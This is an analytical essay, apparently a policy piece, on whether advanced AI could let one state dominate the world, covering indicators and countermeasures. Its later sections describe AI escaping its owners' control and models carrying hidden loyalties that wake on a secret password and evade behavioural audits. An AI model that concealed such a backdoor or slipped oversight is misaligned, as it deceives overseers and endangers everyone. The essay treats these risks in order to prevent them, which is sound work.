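Forethought's researchers take explosive growth much more seriously and are less doubtful about the fourth condition. Davidson's main doubt about the second condition is whether the leader could stop its technology from spreading. MacAskill and Hadshar's argument depends mainly on the third condition, which Lalwani and Winter-Levy dispute for targets with nuclear weapons.

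Others think AI itself would end up in control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers can't reliably choose the goals of the AI they train. They expect that AI much smarter than people, if built with current methods, would kill everyone, including its owners. On this view, the first three conditions might hold briefly, but the fourth would fail because the machines would stop obeying.

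This objection matters most in the futures that contribute most to the total. If a fast explosion had a 50% chance of ending with AI out of anyone's control, the 6.6% in the example would fall to about 3.3%. Ord estimates a 20% chance that people lose control of their future if they create something more intelligent than themselves. Using his estimate instead, the 6.6% would fall to about 5.3%. Neither change would make the world safer, because a different catastrophe would replace the hierarchy.

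### Analogies and simulations

A single vivid case can also distort the estimate, because each case bears on only part of the claim. Someone thinking mainly of the American nuclear monopoly may conclude that nobody would use a decisive lead, and someone thinking of Leopold's Congo may conclude that anyone would. If Britain's loss of its industrial lead persuades a reader to halve the second condition, from 0.6 to 0.3, the high total should fall only from 10% to 5%. The Congo shows what a ruler may do to people who can't resist him, but it doesn't make it more likely that one country will be able to disarm the others.

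Simulation results can also be mistaken for forecasts. RAND's 39% to 62%, for example, are shares of model runs, not real-world probabilities. Even a real probability of a 100-fold income gap would cover only the second condition.

Surveys can mislead in the same way. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced a panel of AI forecasters, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked them to predict what share of the panel would choose each description of AI progress in 2030. A person could be certain that progress would be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After readers pointed this out, the institute that runs the panel corrected its report.

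## Signs to watch for and measures that would prevent it

Outsiders can watch for signs that each of the five conditions is coming true, though nobody can directly measure the probability of a global hierarchy. The thresholds in the last column are rough, untested judgements.

| Condition | Sign | Who publishes it | Latest reading | Reading that would raise concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scarce inputs | American share of AI compute added since 2022 | Epoch AI | 72% (October 2026) | Above 85% |
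| 1. Scarce inputs | Chinese share of rare-earth refining | International Energy Agency | 91% (2024) | Below half, if the United States still controls chips |
| 2. Growing lead | Lag of the best open models behind the best closed ones | Epoch AI | 4 months overall (May 2026), 6 to 7 for cyber tasks (October) | Over a year, or no shorter once research speeds up |
| 2. Growing lead | Share of AI research that AI does with little supervision | Anthropic, for itself | 26% (August 2026) | Most of it, in one company or country |
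| 3. Compelling states | Missile interceptors in orbit | Satellite trackers | None known to be in service | Thousands, under one country's control |
| 4. Ruling by machine | Spending on autonomous weapons | Defence ministries | $54.6 billion requested in the US for 2027 | Rapid growth while the number of soldiers falls |
| 4. Ruling by machine | Legal limits on using the military at home | Legislatures | A general US ban with exceptions | Permission to use armed robots against unrest |
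| 5. Lasting | Number of independent countries | United Nations | 193 members | Several give up control of their armies or courts |
| 5. Lasting | Whether elections change who holds power in the leading country | Election authorities | They did in November 2026 | The losers ignore or postpone an election |

### Compute and access to the best models

Compute is the easiest sign to follow, as long as one sticks to a single measure. Epoch AI's trade data put about 10% of the compute added since 2022 in China, and Epoch AI separately estimated that China had 15% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025. These figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that China lost a third of its share.

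The American share of the world's compute could change quickly because the total is growing fast. If the total grew 2.5-fold in a year and the United States got 90% of the new chips, its share would rise from 72% to 83%.

Concentrated ownership of AI compute is another sign to watch, because a small group could take over five companies more easily than fifty. According to Epoch AI, the five largest owners held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025.

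Deliveries are a more reliable sign than export licences. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the AI chips US officials had approved for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026 had shipped by then.

Rapid growth in American and allied rare earth refining would be a warning sign, because China's hold on rare earths restrains the United States. For China, the equivalent sign would be a rapid rise in chip production. China is still far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

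The lag between open and closed models is a useful sign for the second condition, but it leaves out models that companies keep for themselves. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, might help. Lau and colleagues cite a November Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill to make developers disclose when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

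No good public measure shows how long a country's hospitals and power grid could run without foreign AI. A government could find out by switching the foreign systems off for a day in one region, as companies do when they test their backup power. A country that failed the test would be much easier to coerce, even if its suppliers were friendly today.

### Armed machines and the laws on using them

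The most useful sign for the fourth condition would be the share of a country's armed forces that can fight without human crews. Governments don't publish that figure, and budgets are a poor substitute. The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group for fiscal 2027, about 240 times the previous $226 million. The request is still less than 4% of the roughly $1.5 trillion the administration wanted for defence.

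In September the Pentagon also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Its startup funding is supposed to come from a bill that may not pass, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

The number of armed machines one operator can direct is a better measure of how much an army depends on people than how heavily it uses drones. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, but human operators still direct most of those drones. If one operator could direct 100 machines instead of one, a ruler would need the loyalty of only 1% as many operators to direct the same number of machines.

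Laws are easier to check. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids the army to act as police, but the Insurrection Act lets the president make exceptions. Congress wrote both for human soldiers, who could refuse an order. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgment as the military adopts AI. Neither had passed by late November, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a report first published by The Epoch Times.

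### Sharing ownership and hardware

One way to weaken the first condition is to give more countries a stake in the companies that build AI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that private companies develop AGI under government safety rules, and that people and governments around the world be able to buy shares in them. He would also strengthen corporate governance and protect foreign investors' shares from seizure. He thinks this would be more practical and inclusive than a state project modelled on the Manhattan Project, especially if AGI arrives soon.

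Suppose the companies were worth $10 trillion and governments bought 10% of the shares for the world's 8.3 billion people. Each person's stake would be worth about $120. If the companies' value grew 100-fold, each stake would be worth about $12,000, which would be life-changing in many countries.

The strongest objection to open investment is that shareholders have a claim on profits but don't control the data centres. The host government could freeze foreigners' shares, as the United States and its allies froze Russian reserves. Treaties against this would be hardest to enforce when the shares became most valuable. Open investment would therefore do more to spread wealth than to stop coercion, although foreigners who expected a share of the gains would have less reason to attack the project.

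Putting the chips themselves in many countries, as in the trade Anton Leicht proposes for middle powers, would spread control more directly. But a host country would still depend on the supplier for repairs and replacements. Tracking chips to prevent smuggling also makes it harder to keep them out of the supplier's reach. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

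### Wider access and the danger of misuse

Forethought's researchers recommend that AI companies share their most capable systems with several independent organisations, so that no small group has exclusive use of them. This mainly targets the second condition, but it also helps with the fourth, because others could use equally good AI to detect or resist a coup. Companies could go further and publish their models' weights for anyone to run.

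The main objection is that AI that helps people defend themselves can also help them attack others. Suppose each organisation with access to such AI has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, by misusing the AI or by letting someone steal it. If the chances are independent, the yearly risk is 1% with one organisation, about 5% with five and about 63% with 100. Publishing the weights gives access to far more than 100 organisations, and nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards.

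But if only one organisation has the AI, nobody else may be able to stop it from taking power. In this example, going from one organisation to five adds about four percentage points of misuse risk but may remove much of the risk that one organisation dominates the others. Going from five to 100 adds much more misuse risk and probably less protection against domination than going from one to five.

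The five would have to be independent. Five American companies could restrain one another, but the American government has authority over all of them, so they would protect Americans against a company much better than they would protect foreigners against the United States. To protect foreigners, at least some of the five would have to be in other countries, which American chip controls are meant to prevent.

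Governments already use safety to argue for keeping a lead in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories must stay ahead because their AI is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The danger may be real, but a government that wanted to dominate others would make the same argument. A bill before Congress, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or letting it use them remotely. The ban might prevent some misuse, but it would also strengthen the first two conditions.

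Putting all AI development in one central project would give thieves fewer places to break into. Its developers could also pause to fix a safety problem without worrying that a competitor would overtake them. But whoever controlled the project would have no rival of equal power. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks, and to protect any central project against coups from the start.

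Companies can reduce the conflict by withholding particular skills instead of whole models. For example, a company could block help with designing viruses but let customers abroad use the same model for engineering and medicine. This works less well for hacking, because people need many of the same skills to find weaknesses in their own systems and in other people's.

### Coalitions and agreements between states

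A coalition of middle powers would make the third condition harder to meet by giving its members somewhere else to buy AI, but they would have to pool their resources for it to matter. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 China will have around 15% of the world's AI compute, Europe 5%, and all other countries except the United States 11%. Europe and those other countries would together have 16%, so a coalition would have about as much compute as China only if nearly all of them joined.

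The strongest objection is Leicht's own prediction that such a coalition won't form. American companies also own many of the data centres in those countries, so a coalition might control less compute than it appeared to have.

An agreement between the United States and China could address both the second and third conditions. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2025 that the two countries lead a treaty to cap the compute used to train AI and monitor large groups of chips. They mainly aimed to prevent AI from escaping human control, but a cap would also keep one country from getting far ahead.

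A treaty between the two strongest powers would be hard to verify. Estimates of chip smuggling into China vary so widely that inspectors wouldn't know how many chips to look for. Countries outside the treaty might also worry that the two powers were agreeing to keep everyone else behind.

The two governments have so far agreed to much less. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue, to meet by November, on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent said its aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Such a channel could help prevent an accidental war, but it wouldn't stop either country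 from gaining the power to compel the other.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. He also said the agreement would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). One officer's approval of an attack by 10,000 drones might be enough to satisfy it. The pledge bears only slightly on the fourth condition, because it covers military operations and not the policing of a population.

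### AI that obeys the law

To make the fourth condition harder to meet, Forethought's researchers want developers to train AI systems to follow the law even when their owner orders them to break it. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to keep any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup.

That last rule would have to be strict, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions, or perhaps 2,000 soldiers. If an army had 200,000 armed robots and each was as useful in a coup as a soldier, the army would have to divide control among more than 100 commanders to keep each below 2,000 robots. Dividing control this finely would make it harder to fight a war, so generals would probably resist it.

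Training AI to obey the law also leaves gaps. Forethought describes a scenario in which an AI company replaces its senior engineers with AI trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers argue that these would harm productivity. The AI then carries out instructions that are legal but could later make a coup possible, such as building a hidden loyalty into the next model. Forethought therefore also proposes specific rules requiring AI to refuse to help anyone plant hidden loyalties or get around security.

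The biggest weakness of requiring robots to obey the law is that a country's laws may not protect foreigners, as in Leopold's Congo. Robots that obeyed American or Chinese law might refuse to help a president overthrow the constitution, but still enforce a blockade that the legislature had approved. The requirement is therefore much better at preventing a small group from seizing a state than at preventing that state from dominating others.

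### Audits and the White House accord

Rules like these are of little use if nobody can tell whether an AI system follows them. Forethought proposes that auditors look for hidden loyalties in the models, their training data and their training code. Testing how a model behaves isn't enough, because it could be disloyal only when it sees a secret password. If the password were 12 random letters, an auditor who tried a billion a second would need about three years to try all of the roughly 95 million billion possibilities. Auditors who could read the training data might find the password much sooner.

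The strongest objection to audits is that the company being inspected may have better AI than the inspectors and could use it to hide what it has done. The problem may be getting worse. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that, according to Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, more powerful models are harder to oversee and their behavior is getting harder to explain.

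Outside audits are part of the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking it didn't intend.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
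4. A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A new government group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, 120 days after Trump announced the group, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

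The accord does little about the fourth condition. It has no common auditor or testing method, and its controls are meant to catch AI that does something its company didn't intend, so they may miss a hidden loyalty that a chief executive ordered engineers to build in. Some companies have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. Those evaluators could learn more than an occasional visitor, especially if they could see training code, but the company can ask them to leave.

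### State laws and who could remove the safeguards

State laws could make some of these checks compulsory. California's 2025 law requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Utah considered a similar bill this year that would also have let whistleblowers sue. It cleared a House committee without opposition but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

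Congress may limit how states regulate AI. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for outside audits, risk disclosure and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in November Trahan published an outline under which stronger state laws would remain in force. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, argues that companies need one consistent standard and that conflicting rules would hurt small businesses most.

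Several regulators are harder to capture than one, although Schruers has a point about cost. A president who wanted to weaken audits could replace the head of a federal agency, but would have a much harder time with the attorney general of a state governed by the other party. This matters because, as Forethought acknowledges, a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. Forethought still expects safeguards to help, partly because leaders may never consider a coup if they don't see a clear opportunity.

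Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but lawmakers haven't agreed on which AI measures to pass. Some want certain companies to keep a "kill switch" that can stop their AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. A kill switch could keep AI under human control, but would also make it easier to cut off a foreign hospital that relied on the system. A ban could stop an American company from gaining a decisive lead, but without a treaty it wouldn't stop a Chinese one.

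Requirements to publish safety plans or report incidents mainly affect the fourth condition, because they make it harder to prepare a coup in secret. They offer much less protection to people outside the United States, who can't vote for the legislators who might repeal them.
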